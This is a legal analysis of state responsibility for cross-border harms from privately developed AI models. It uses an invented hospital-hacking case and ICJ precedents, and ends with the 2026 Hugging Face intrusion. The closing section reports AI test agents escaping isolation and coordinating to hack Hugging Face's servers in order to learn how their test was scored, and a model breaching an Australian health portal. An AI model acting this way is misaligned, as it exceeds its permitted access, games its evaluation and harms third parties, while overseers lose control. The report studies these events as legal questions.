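# Can states be held responsible for harms from AI models their companies deploy abroad?

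## The question, the legal terms and a worked example

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation to other states and what it must do to remedy the breach. Its rules developed around soldiers, police, officials and government-sponsored armed groups, and mostly did not cover private companies. A firm that injures someone abroad is accountable to the injured person under some country's ordinary liability law, and the firm's government usually bears no responsibility. AI developers strain this arrangement because a company in one country can make a model available to users almost everywhere on the day of its release, and only its home government may have direct power over it.

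The question is whether the home state, where the company is based and develops the model, is legally responsible when the model harms people in another country, the affected state. If the home state cannot be held responsible, a further question is whether the victims can hold the company liable. No international court, and none of the expert committees that monitor human rights treaties, appears yet to have held a state responsible for harm from a private company's AI model. There is also little scholarship. Boutin's 2023 article, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, called the subject "relatively underexplored", and it deals with military use, where the state itself uses the system. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security essay from the non-profit Partnership on AI, covers private systems, but says only that international law "arguably"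 requires states to take care over the AI agents that companies build on their territory. Any answer therefore has to rely on analogies with cases about guerrillas, massacres, mines and greenhouse gases.

### The hospital in state B

This report uses one invented case throughout. A company in state A (the home state) offers a general-purpose AI model to customers around the world. A criminal uses the model to break into the network of a hospital in state B (the affected state) and disable its computers, and a patient who needed urgent treatment dies. The criminal does not work for any government, and the police never identify them. The patient's family and the government of B both want compensation, and B also wants A to make sure that nothing similar happens again.

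The facts come in three versions:

- **Version one: a hosted model.** The model runs on the company's own servers. The company could have seen the criminal's requests, refused them and closed the account.
- **Version two: an open-weight model.** The company has published the model's trained parameters, and the criminal has downloaded them and runs the model on a private machine. The company sees nothing and can withdraw nothing.
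- **Version three: an agent that nobody told to attack.** A user gives an ordinary task to an AI agent, a model that can act on computers by itself, running on the company's servers. The agent breaks into the hospital's network on the way to finishing the task, and the damage follows.

The company has about as much power to intervene in version three as in version one, but no one in version three meant any harm.

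### Three different claims

People who say that "state A is responsible" for the patient's death may mean different things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from switching between those meanings.

They may mean that the company's conduct legally counts as A's own act, as if a ministry had done it. This is the attribution claim.

They may instead mean that the company acted as a private business and that A broke its own duty by failing to prevent the harm, for instance by leaving dangerous models unsupervised. This failure-to-prevent claim depends on whether A exercised due diligence, the care a state must take to stop others from causing harm, so harm alone does not make A responsible.

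Or they may mean that the company should pay. That claim does not require any state to have done wrong. The family would bring it in a national court under the law of negligence or product liability. International law mostly does not provide such a claim because, as Just Security notes, companies are not bound by international law and have only the voluntary UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to follow. Luo (2026), a paper on the firms that supply computing power for AI, asks how states could carry out their own duties by regulating these firms. It does not argue that private providers themselves owe a general duty of due diligence under international law.

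The claim against A and the claim against the company can each succeed without the other. If A regulated sensibly but the company was careless, only the company pays. Conversely, the company may have complied with every rule in A because A had hardly any, and that lack of rules would be the core of B's complaint against A.

### When conduct counts as the state's

The rules on attribution come mainly from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Commission is a body of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to develop and codify international law. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

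Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission counts as the state's under international law and breaches an obligation the state owes. Discussions of AI tend to focus on the first element, attribution, and overlook the second. If a ministry in A had built the model and sold access to it, attribution would be beyond dispute, but B would still have to identify the obligation that A breached by selling access to a general-purpose model.

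Article 4 covers state organs: ministries, legislatures, courts, the army, regional governments, and any other person or body with that status under the state's own law. A private developer is none of these. If A's army had attacked the hospital with the company's model, A would be responsible for the army's conduct under Article 4, regardless of the company's status.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have power under the state's law to exercise governmental authority, while they are using that power. The Commission's examples include private security firms that run prisons. An AI company that decided visa applications on A's behalf could come under Article 5 for those decisions, but the article would not cover its sale of the same model to the public.

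Article 11 covers private conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The standard example is the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, which became Iran's act once its leaders had approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. Praise alone is not enough, so if a minister in A called the company a national champion the day after the hospital outage, A would not have adopted the company's conduct.

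That leaves Article 8, which claims about private actors usually rely on. It covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carry out the conduct at issue.

### Effective control

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, had already decided how much control over a group makes a state responsible for the group's acts. Its ruling in *Nicaragua v United States* (1986) came fifteen years before the Commission finished. Nicaragua wanted the United States held responsible for killings, torture and kidnappings by the contras, the rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court found that US authorities had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force, and that for at least one period the contras could not have carried out their most important operations without American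 support.

The Court first considered whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that the law should treat them as an American organ, and found too little proof. The contras had gone on fighting after authorisation for military aid ended in October 1984. The power to cut off aid gave the United States potential control over them, but the judges wanted evidence of how far it had actually used that potential. The Court then turned to the particular abuses. It held that, on the evidence, even a decisive American part in financing and training the contras, choosing their targets and planning the whole operation did not make the United States responsible for those abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The United States was therefore responsible for its own conduct towards Nicaragua,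 but not for the contras' acts. Its own conduct included distributing a CIA manual on psychological warfare, and the Court held that it had thereby encouraged abuses that it did not legally commit.

The Court kept to this test in *Bosnia v Serbia* (2007), a case about the massacre of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the government in Belgrade gave the Bosnian Serb army substantial financial support and paid the salaries of some of its officers. The Court still required proof that Belgrade had given instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which violations occurred. General influence over the army's activities was not enough. On the evidence, members of the army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. The Court found, by thirteen votes to two,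 that Serbia had not committed genocide.

The test has serious critics. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh, one of the two dissenters on that point, thought it too strict where the state and the armed group shared an ethnicity and a criminal purpose. He preferred the "overall control" test, which came from the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Under that test, a state is responsible for an organised armed group's conduct if it finances or equips the group and also helps plan its military activity in general. The state need not have given orders about a particular attack.

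The choice between these tests can decide a case about militias, but it hardly matters for an ordinary AI company, because the state's control over the company meets neither test. State A has registered the company and taxes it, and perhaps also subsidises it and buys its products. A could also pass a law closing the company down. But that kind of potential for control was not enough in *Nicaragua*, and A has had no part in planning what the company does. State-backed developers are a harder case, discussed in connection with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

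AI companies do not always do what their home states want. *Code of War* (2026), an article on the international criminal law blog Contrario ICL, describes how the US Department of Defense sought to use Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. A company that can refuse its own defence ministry is hard to describe as the ministry's instrument. One refusal is little evidence about other companies, though, and a government that did direct a particular use of a model would be responsible for that use under Article 8.

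The hospital case has a further gap, because in versions one and two the criminal attacked the hospital. Even if A completely controlled the company, B would have shown only that A offered a model to the public, and the break-in would still be the act of someone unconnected to A or the company. Version three narrows this gap, since no criminal stands between the company and the hospital. The agent's break-in might well count as the company's conduct, but it would still not be A's conduct unless A had directed it. Just Security says that the actions of AI agents are "not directly attributable to a state". That is right for agents that private firms run, but too broad for an agent that A's intelligence service had sent out.

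### Failing to prevent

The failure-to-prevent claim also needs attribution, since Article 2 applies to every wrongful act, but here that is easy. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, compared states' reports on how they think international law applies to cyberspace, and concluded that attribution in such cases is far more straightforward than states seem to realise. When a state fails to prevent or halt a cyber operation, the relevant conduct is its own omission. A's legislature and regulators are organs under Article 4, so their inaction is A's inaction, whoever the attacker was. Besson (2023), in *Due diligence in international law*, also distinguishes a state's responsibility for its own negligence from the attribution of private persons' conduct. The remaining dispute is whether A owed a duty to act at all, and the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change is now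 the main authority on a state's duty to regulate private companies.

*Bosnia v Serbia* is the clearest example of the two claims having different outcomes on the same facts. The ICJ found that the genocide was not Serbia's act, but held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent it. That duty was one of conduct, so a state must use all means reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government had and could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, yet it did nothing. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia could certainly have stopped the killing, only that Serbia had means of influence and manifestly refrained from using them.

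There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to AI. First, the duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court declined to set a general rule for other duties to prevent. Second, Belgrade had influence over the killers themselves, whereas A has power over the company and, in version one, only the company has power over the criminal.

A state that breaches its duty to prevent harm may still owe no compensation. In the full judgment, the ICJ (2007) asked whether Bosnia had shown, with a sufficient degree of certainty, that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Bosnia had not, so the remedy was a declaration that Serbia had broken the Convention, with no compensation for the failure to prevent. In the hospital case, B would have to prove that proper supervision in A would have stopped the attack. It might manage that in version one if the company's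 records showed that a routine check would have caught the criminal. In version two, A could reply that the criminal would have downloaded another model.

B wants more than compensation, though. As Boutin stresses, a responsible state must also stop the wrongful conduct and, where appropriate, give assurances that it will not happen again, and its responsibility can arise while a system is still in development. These obligations may matter more to B than a payment, although in *Bosnia v Serbia* the Court did not think the case called for guarantees of non-repetition.

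### What "jurisdiction" means

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for at least three things, and a claim can satisfy one sense of it and fail on another.

Jurisdiction can mean a state's power to regulate. State A plainly has this power over a company on its territory, and could require it to test its models or check its customers. A could also act through the suppliers of computing power, who, as Luo points out, can identify customers, keep records and in some cases cut off access. State B may also regulate services that people use, or that cause damage, on its territory, but its police cannot seize a server in A without A's consent.

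Jurisdiction can mean a court's power to hear a case, which the ICJ has only over states that have consented to it. In *Bosnia v Serbia*, the only basis for consent was a clause of the Genocide Convention, so the Court could not rule on breaches of any other obligation, however grave. State B would need a treaty with a similar clause that covered the harm, or a general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction by both states. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986 and China has none, and most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries.

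The family cannot go to the Court either, because only states can be parties there. They can sue the company in a national court if that court has power over the company and does not send the case elsewhere under *forum non conveniens*. This rule lets some courts decline a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. Suing A itself in B's courts would usually fail, because states are immune from one another's courts for most governmental acts.

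Finally, in human rights law "jurisdiction" means the link that must exist between a person and a state before the person can claim rights from that state under a treaty. Being on the state's territory or in the hands of its agents abroad normally creates the link. The patient was in a hospital in B, with no official of A nearby. Just Security says that states must prevent human rights harms from AI agents within "and arguably beyond" their borders, and the family's claim against A depends on that arguable duty beyond borders. A has all the power it needs over the company that made the model, but on the traditional view it owes the patient nothing under a human rights treaty. B clearly had jurisdiction over the patient, so the family's easiest human rights claim may be against its own government, for leaving the hospital's computers so poorly defended.

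## Climate change at the International Court of Justice: a state's duty to regulate private companies

If B complains that A failed to supervise the company, B must identify the obligation that A broke. The best candidate is the duty to prevent, which requires a state to use due diligence to keep activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm abroad. Arbitrators and judges developed this duty in disputes over a smelter, a minefield and a pulp mill. In 2025 the ICJ applied it to greenhouse gases, many of which come from private businesses, and gave its fullest account so far of what a state must do about companies it does not run.

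### A smelter, a minefield and a pulp mill

A private Canadian company ran a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the US border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged land in Washington State. In a 1935 convention with the United States, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let three arbitrators deal with the rest. The UN's collection of arbitral awards includes the convention and the arbitrators' decisions (UNRIAA, *Trail smelter case*, 1952).

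In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. They limited the rule to cases "of serious consequence" with "clear and convincing evidence" of injury. They also held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter". Read literally, this is the attribution claim, which would make A answerable for whatever its AI companies do. But the arbitrators never explained why a private firm's conduct counted as Canada's, and they had noted in 1938 that Canada accepted responsibility for the damage by signing the convention. The 1941 decision added that, apart from the convention, Canada had a duty to see that the smelter's conduct met Canada's own obligations. Later law has built on this duty to supervise.

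The award is also a weak precedent because the arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution and relied on US Supreme Court cases between American states, as the convention allowed. Their remedy is more relevant to B, which wants protection as well as money. From 1938 to 1940, two scientists used balloons, aircraft and automatic recorders to learn when the gas came down in the valley, and the tribunal then imposed lasting controls on how the smelter operated.

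A broader rule came from a case about a minefield. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it in 1945, but three weeks after the explosions its minesweepers cut 22 newly laid mines there. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) recounts that Britain first suggested Albania had laid the mines, then argued that Yugoslavia had done so with Albania's connivance. The Court found no proof of either and treated the minelayers as unknown. Britain won on the narrower argument that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

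The Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not prove that it knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because that control kept Britain from gathering direct evidence, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested about the British minesweeping but not about the mines. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest was 500 metres from the shore. In a test by the Court's experts, observers at an Albanian lookout point could see and hear a blacked-out boat sail past on a moonless night.

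Albania should therefore have warned the British ships, which its lookouts had reported two hours before the first explosion. According to IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), a teaching text from New York University, the Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5. One principle the Court relied on was that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

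In both the hospital case and *Corfu Channel*, nobody has identified the attacker. B would have to show that officials in A knew criminals were using the model for break-ins, perhaps because the company had told them. That would be harder than proving what Albania knew, because Albania's own soldiers watched the channel, whereas in version one the company, not the government, holds the records of the criminal's requests. *Corfu Channel* would at least let B argue from circumstantial evidence, since the direct evidence is in A.

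Argentina's pulp mill case against Uruguay was about the care a state must take before harm occurs. Uruguay had authorised two mills on its border river with Argentina, and one began operating in November 2007. Argentina sued under a 1975 treaty on the river. According to the International Court of Justice's overview, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, Uruguay had broken the treaty by issuing the first environmental authorisations without informing the joint river commission. But there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence or that the mill had harmed the river. Argentina had wanted the mill dismantled, but the Court instead declared that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties.

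The Court's 2010 judgment in Pulp Mills (Argentina v. Uruguay) is still the usual starting point on due diligence. A state must adopt appropriate rules, enforce them vigilantly and keep administrative control over operators. It has not been diligent if it allows an industrial project that may do significant harm across the border without first assessing the effects. The result is also a warning to states seeking compensation, because the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but did not order it to pay.

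### What the Court decided in 2025

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court what international law requires of states on climate change, and what the legal consequences are if they don't comply. The Court's fifteen judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025).

The Court held that the duty to prevent harm applies to greenhouse gas emissions, even though the harm they do is diffuse. Some governments had argued that the duty covered only direct cross-border harm, like the fumes from the Trail smelter, and not a cumulative, global process. The Court had already extended the duty to areas beyond any state's territory in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The duty is customary law, so it binds even states that have joined none of the climate treaties.

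The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm. The Court assesses the probability and severity of the harm together, and expects more care as they increase. Like Serbia's duty to prevent genocide, this is a duty of conduct, so harm alone does not put a state in breach.

The due diligence required of a state normally depends on its circumstances. The Court thought that climate change also required a general standard, because the science had "indisputably established" the risk and because every state contributes to climate change and suffers from it. It called this standard "stringent" and asked for a heightened degree of vigilance.

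Several factors determine what a state has to do. It needs a working system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement that covers private operators as well as public ones. It must seek scientific information as far as its capacity allows, and the standard can rise as knowledge improves. It should use readily available technology that would deal with a risk, although cost matters. International standards count even when they are not binding. States with more money and better institutions must do more. A state must not wait for scientific certainty, and it fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". It must also assess the risks of major projects in advance, and sometimes notify and consult the states that may be harmed.

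If the same duty covered AI, a court would ask similar questions about A. Did A have a law on dangerous models, and an agency that enforced it? Had its officials tried to find out how much models help people break into computers? Did they require the company to take cheap precautions, such as reviewing accounts that showed signs of hacking? If they knew of a danger to hospitals abroad, did they tell B? The countries where most leading developers are based could hardly argue that they lacked the means to do this.

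### Whose failure, and whose share

Some governments told the Court that they could not be responsible for private companies' emissions, because those emissions were not the state's conduct. The Court answered this argument in paragraphs 427 to 431 of the United Nations text, the part of the opinion that matters most for AI.

The Court explained that the wrongful act is the state's breach of its own obligation, not the emission itself. States must regulate private actors as a matter of due diligence. The relevant conduct is the state's own failure to regulate, so the question of attributing the company's conduct to the state "does not arise". A state may therefore be responsible if it has not taken the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction. Schmid and Erceiş made the same argument about omissions for cyber operations, and it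 now has the authority of the whole Court.

The Court also gave examples of a state's failure to take appropriate action, including producing and consuming fossil fuels, granting exploration licences and paying subsidies. It said only that these "may" amount to a wrongful act, and it found no particular state in breach. By analogy, B could point to any subsidies or permits that A gave the company, as well as to gaps in A's laws. A subsidy or permit would not be unlawful in itself, but it would help to show that A encouraged an activity whose risks it had done little to limit.

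Other governments argued that too many states had contributed to climate change for the law to single out any of them. The Court replied that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present, and that the law can deal with several responsible states at once. It relied on its earlier ruling, about Uganda's part in the war in the Congo, that responsibility for an injury with several causes should in some situations be divided among those who caused it. Each injured state may bring a claim against any state whose wrongful act contributed to the damage, without having to sue them all.

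Suppose the criminal lived in a third country whose police had ignored repeated warnings about him. B could then make a claim against both that country and A, or against A alone. A could not escape responsibility by pointing to the other country's failure, though it could argue that it should pay for only part of the loss.

### Causation

Under the Court's reasoning, a state can be responsible without having caused any damage, but an injured state that asks for reparation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its injury.

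The Court held that a claimant must prove causation, rejecting some governments' argument that nobody could ever meet this test for climate change and others' argument that it should presume causation. Other contributing causes do not excuse a state from paying. For climate change, the claimant must show that human emissions caused a particular event or trend, such as a heatwave, and then how much of the resulting damage is due to a particular state. Science can often settle the first question. The second depends on the facts of each claim, and the Court admitted that the link is "more tenuous" than for local pollution. If a state proves the link but not the exact extent of its loss, a court may exceptionally award an overall sum on equitable grounds.

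In some ways the hospital case is easier than a climate case, because it concerns one event on one day. Investigators can examine the hospital's network, and in version one the company's records could show what the model contributed. The hard part is A's omission, because B, like Bosnia, would have to prove that diligence would have averted the harm. B would also have to address the fact that a person chose to attack a hospital. The Court had no reason to consider that kind of intervening decision, since greenhouse gases warm the planet whatever anyone intends. That difficulty doesn't arise in version three, because nobody chose the attack.

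B would have less trouble with its demand for proper supervision in future, because a state must end a continuing breach even if no one has proved damage.

### How far the reasoning reaches AI

The opinion is about climate change, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. The part about private companies carries over most easily, because the Court supported it with earlier cases on other subjects, *Pulp Mills* and its 1980 judgment on the US hostages in Tehran. If state A has a duty to prevent harm from AI models, it cannot defend itself by saying that the company is private. But the reasoning assumes that such a duty exists. The Court could assume this for the environment, where it had recognised a duty decades earlier, but it has never recognised one for software. Whether the duty covers digital harm comes up again with the Hugging Face intrusion.

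The Court's answer to the problem of many contributors and its treatment of scientific uncertainty should also apply to AI. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI models are, but under the precautionary approach A could not use that disagreement as a reason to do nothing. It is less clear how much the approach would require of A. Documented attacks with similar models would surely be "plausible indications" of a risk to hospitals. A forecast about the abilities of future models is weaker evidence, and a court might well accept that A could reasonably wait.

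The "stringent" standard is much harder to apply to AI. It rests on a scientific consensus that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, has been assembling for decades, and the climate treaties give it much of its detail. The Court held that a state's compliance with those treaties suggests that it has substantially met its customary duty. AI has no comparable treaty system, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI only in August 2025. Without agreed science or targets, a court would probably apply the ordinary test of what was reasonable for A in the circumstances. That test could still be demanding where the danger was grave and obvious, but B would have no accepted measure of what A should have done.

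Fewer states could probably bring a claim over the hospital attack than over climate harm. The Court regards the atmosphere as a common concern, so any state may demand that another stop breaching its climate obligations, though only injured states can claim reparation for themselves. An attack on one hospital does not obviously damage anything that belongs to everyone, so B would probably have to complain alone. The family's position depends on human rights treaties, discussed below under *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal*.

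The Court spoke of activities in a state's territory or under its jurisdiction or control, but did not say whether a home state must also regulate what its companies do in other countries. This matters because a dispute can leave out the home state, as *Pulp Mills* did. A Finnish company ran the working mill, but Argentina brought its case against Uruguay, where the mill stood, and Finland had no part in it. If the AI company develops and runs its model in A, the activity is plainly in A's territory. If a subsidiary serves customers in B from a data centre in a third country, A could argue that the third country should have supervised the subsidiary. B would reply that the people who can change or withdraw the model are still in A.

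The strongest objection to the analogy comes from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Article 1 covers only activities that risk causing significant harm across borders "through their physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy. Its commentary explains that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. For example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode, but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war.

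That example is awkward for B. In version one, the harm came from what the criminal chose to do with the model, much like the use of stockpiled weapons. Version three is a little better for B because the agent did the damage without anyone choosing it, but an instruction sent over a network is still not much like smoke or an explosion. Pointing out that the patient's death was physical would not help B, because the Commission's test also depends on how the harm came about.

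B can point out that the Commission used these words to limit the scope of one project, not to declare that states have no duty to prevent other kinds of harm. The duty in *Corfu Channel* has no such limit, since it covers acts contrary to the rights of other states. The articles are also not binding, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a page on the history of the project, lists no treaty that came out of them. Still, the Court drew on the commentary in 2025 when it explained why richer states must do more, so A would certainly cite the limit. The Court has never decided whether the customary duty is limited to physical effects.

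### Where B could bring the claim

A state with a good claim still needs a court that can hear it, and the older cases were heard only because the respondent state had agreed. Canada signed the convention on the smelter. Uruguay had accepted a treaty clause that sent disputes about the river to the ICJ. Albania objected to the Court's jurisdiction and lost, and on the same day it signed an agreement with Britain to submit the questions about the explosions to the Court. A state that agrees to a hearing may still not pay promptly. In December 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, but the two countries settled the debt only in the 1990s.

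Neither the United States nor China has generally accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so B would need a special agreement or a treaty clause to bring a case against either. A government that expected to lose would have little reason to sign a special agreement. The UN's 1992 climate convention has a clause that allows disputes to go to the ICJ or to arbitration, but only between states that have opted in, and neither country has. No treaty on AI obliges either of them to appear before the Court.

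B could instead try to persuade the General Assembly to ask for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did for climate change. The request would need an Assembly vote, but no state could block it by refusing consent. Advisory opinions do not bind states, although Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* describes their authority as "highly persuasive". An opinion would not settle the hospital case, because the Court answers the general legal question and leaves the responsibility of particular states to other proceedings. But B could learn from it whether the duty to prevent covers AI at all, which is what B most needs to know before it negotiates.

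B's own courts would usually have to dismiss a claim against A because of state immunity. The ICJ held in *Germany v Italy* (2012) that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts, and that the seriousness of the crimes made no difference.

One important exception to state immunity covers a state's commercial dealings. The family might be able to use it if A itself had sold the model to the hospital, but regulating companies is a governmental activity. Many countries also allow claims for death or injury on their own territory. The UN's 2004 convention on state immunity, which is not in force, includes this exception only where the act or omission took place at least partly in that territory and the person responsible was there at the time. A's regulators failed to act in A and never went to B, so the convention's exception would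 not apply.

A US case over the COVID-19 pandemic shows how these rules work when a government is accused of failing to contain a danger. The state of Missouri sued China, alleging among other things that it had allowed the virus to spread. In January 2024 a federal appeals court held that China was immune from every claim except the one that it had hoarded protective equipment, which the court treated as commercial activity. China did not defend the case, and in March 2025 a trial judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion on that claim.

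The family could also sue in A's own courts. International immunity does not protect A there, but A's domestic law may. If A were the United States, the family would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims against the government for its employees' negligence but excludes those "arising in a foreign country". In *Sosa v Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if officials made the careless decision in the United States.

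## The Hugging Face intrusion: whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI agents

In July 2026, something close to version three of the hospital case happened. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The climate opinion left open whether a state's duty to prevent harm abroad extends to harm that travels through computer networks. No court has ruled on the incident, but the published accounts provide real facts for considering that question.

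### The incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including a research model that it did not plan to release. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but failed at both. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

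METR traced the attack to how the test was scored. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task but took part anyway. The attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its scoring software never made the check they were trying to bypass. METR took no fee and had access to more than a thousand full transcripts, but it read them with AI tools that it called "often-unreliable", so its figures are approximate.

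The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It later called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

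California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money and $2,500 for each violation. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has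 found.

### Where the victims were, and who complained

Hugging Face has an office in Paris as well as its American business, so France might have had an interest in the attack. OpenAI reported that the agents took credentials from servers in four regions, but it did not name any countries. Xinhua reports that the agents reached five customers' datasets, and the owners could live anywhere. No foreign government appears to have complained. On the known facts, an American company's agents harmed another American company, and the law on cross-border harm barely applies to that.

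When OpenAI reviewed its other tests, it found a case that did cross a border. On 18 June, one of its models broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. (OpenAI confirms the June date, though an early press report said 18 July.) The model ran commands and took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), which calls the intrusion the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. OpenAI has found no sign that the model reached anyone's medical records.

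Australia is therefore the closest example so far of state B, and it complained to the company. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". He also objected to the delay. OpenAI had known of the suspected breach since mid-August but told Australia only on 10 September, in an email to a department's general address. McGuirk's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that in November the government announced an AI safety regulator and said it would consider changing the criminal law, since it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

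In the reported statements, no one accuses the United States of breaking an obligation. Australia knows that such a claim is possible in principle, since *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace*, a paper from its foreign ministry (DFAT), says that a state injured by another state's unlawful cyber conduct may demand that it stop and make full reparation. Governments have many reasons not to accuse an ally, so Australia's silence proves little about the law. The harm was also slight, so a duty that covers only significant harm may not have applied. Still, a customary rule depends on states treating it as law, and Australia, which had a real grievance, dealt with the company and looked to its own legislation.

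### The dispute over cyber due diligence

Coco and Dias (2021), in *Cyber Due Diligence*, argue that older protective duties already apply to computers by default, because states never confined those duties to a particular technology. Lawyers usually ask instead whether states have agreed on a special due diligence rule for cyberspace, and those who find none tend to conclude that states owe each other no care there at all. The older duties form what Coco and Dias call a "patchwork", which includes the *Corfu Channel* duty not to knowingly let anyone use one's territory against other states' rights, the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, and the duties to protect people under human rights treaties and the laws of war. Dias has since extended the argument to AI agents, more cautiously, in the Just Security essay.

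Several governments agree that a binding duty exists. Finland said in 2020 that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to cause serious harm to another state, by computer or by any other means. France had taken a similar position in 2019. The Netherlands said the same year that it accepted due diligence as an obligation in its own right, while acknowledging that not every country did. The International Law Commission limits the duty to physical consequences, but the Dutch government requires only that the consequences of a cyber operation be serious, even if they include no physical damage.

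Those who deny that states have a binding duty can point to what states have written. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow wrongful acts by computer from their territory, but listed this as a voluntary norm. Jack Kenny's *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, a 2024 article in the International and Comparative Law Quarterly, concludes that due diligence in cyberspace is still voluntary. Britain argued in 2021 that states would not have called the norm non-binding if they already thought it was law. New Zealand and Israel have also doubted that customary law includes such a duty. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and belief in a legal duty needed to establish a general obligation of due diligence. The American position matters most for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic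 and Google are American companies.

The outcome depends largely on which side bears the burden of proof. If due diligence in cyberspace would be a new rule, its supporters must show that states generally follow it as law, and they can't while so many governments deny it. The United States could add that a custom does not bind a state that consistently objected while it was forming. If the old duties simply apply to new tools, the sceptics must show that states made an exception for computers, and there is no sign of one. The ICJ's past rulings favour Coco and Dias on this point. In 1996 it held that the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons, although those laws are older than the bomb, and in 2025 it applied a duty that grew out of a dispute about a smelter to the whole atmosphere. But it has never applied that duty outside environmental law.

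The *Corfu Channel* duty would not help B much, because it requires A to act only once its officials know about an attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential academic restatement of the law on cyber operations, accepts a duty of this kind but concludes that it does not require states to take general preventive measures. In version three, A's officials would probably have learned of the agent's attack only after the patient was dead. To hold A responsible for leaving its AI companies unsupervised beforehand, B would have to rely on the duty to prevent significant harm, which is the one least certain to apply in cyberspace.

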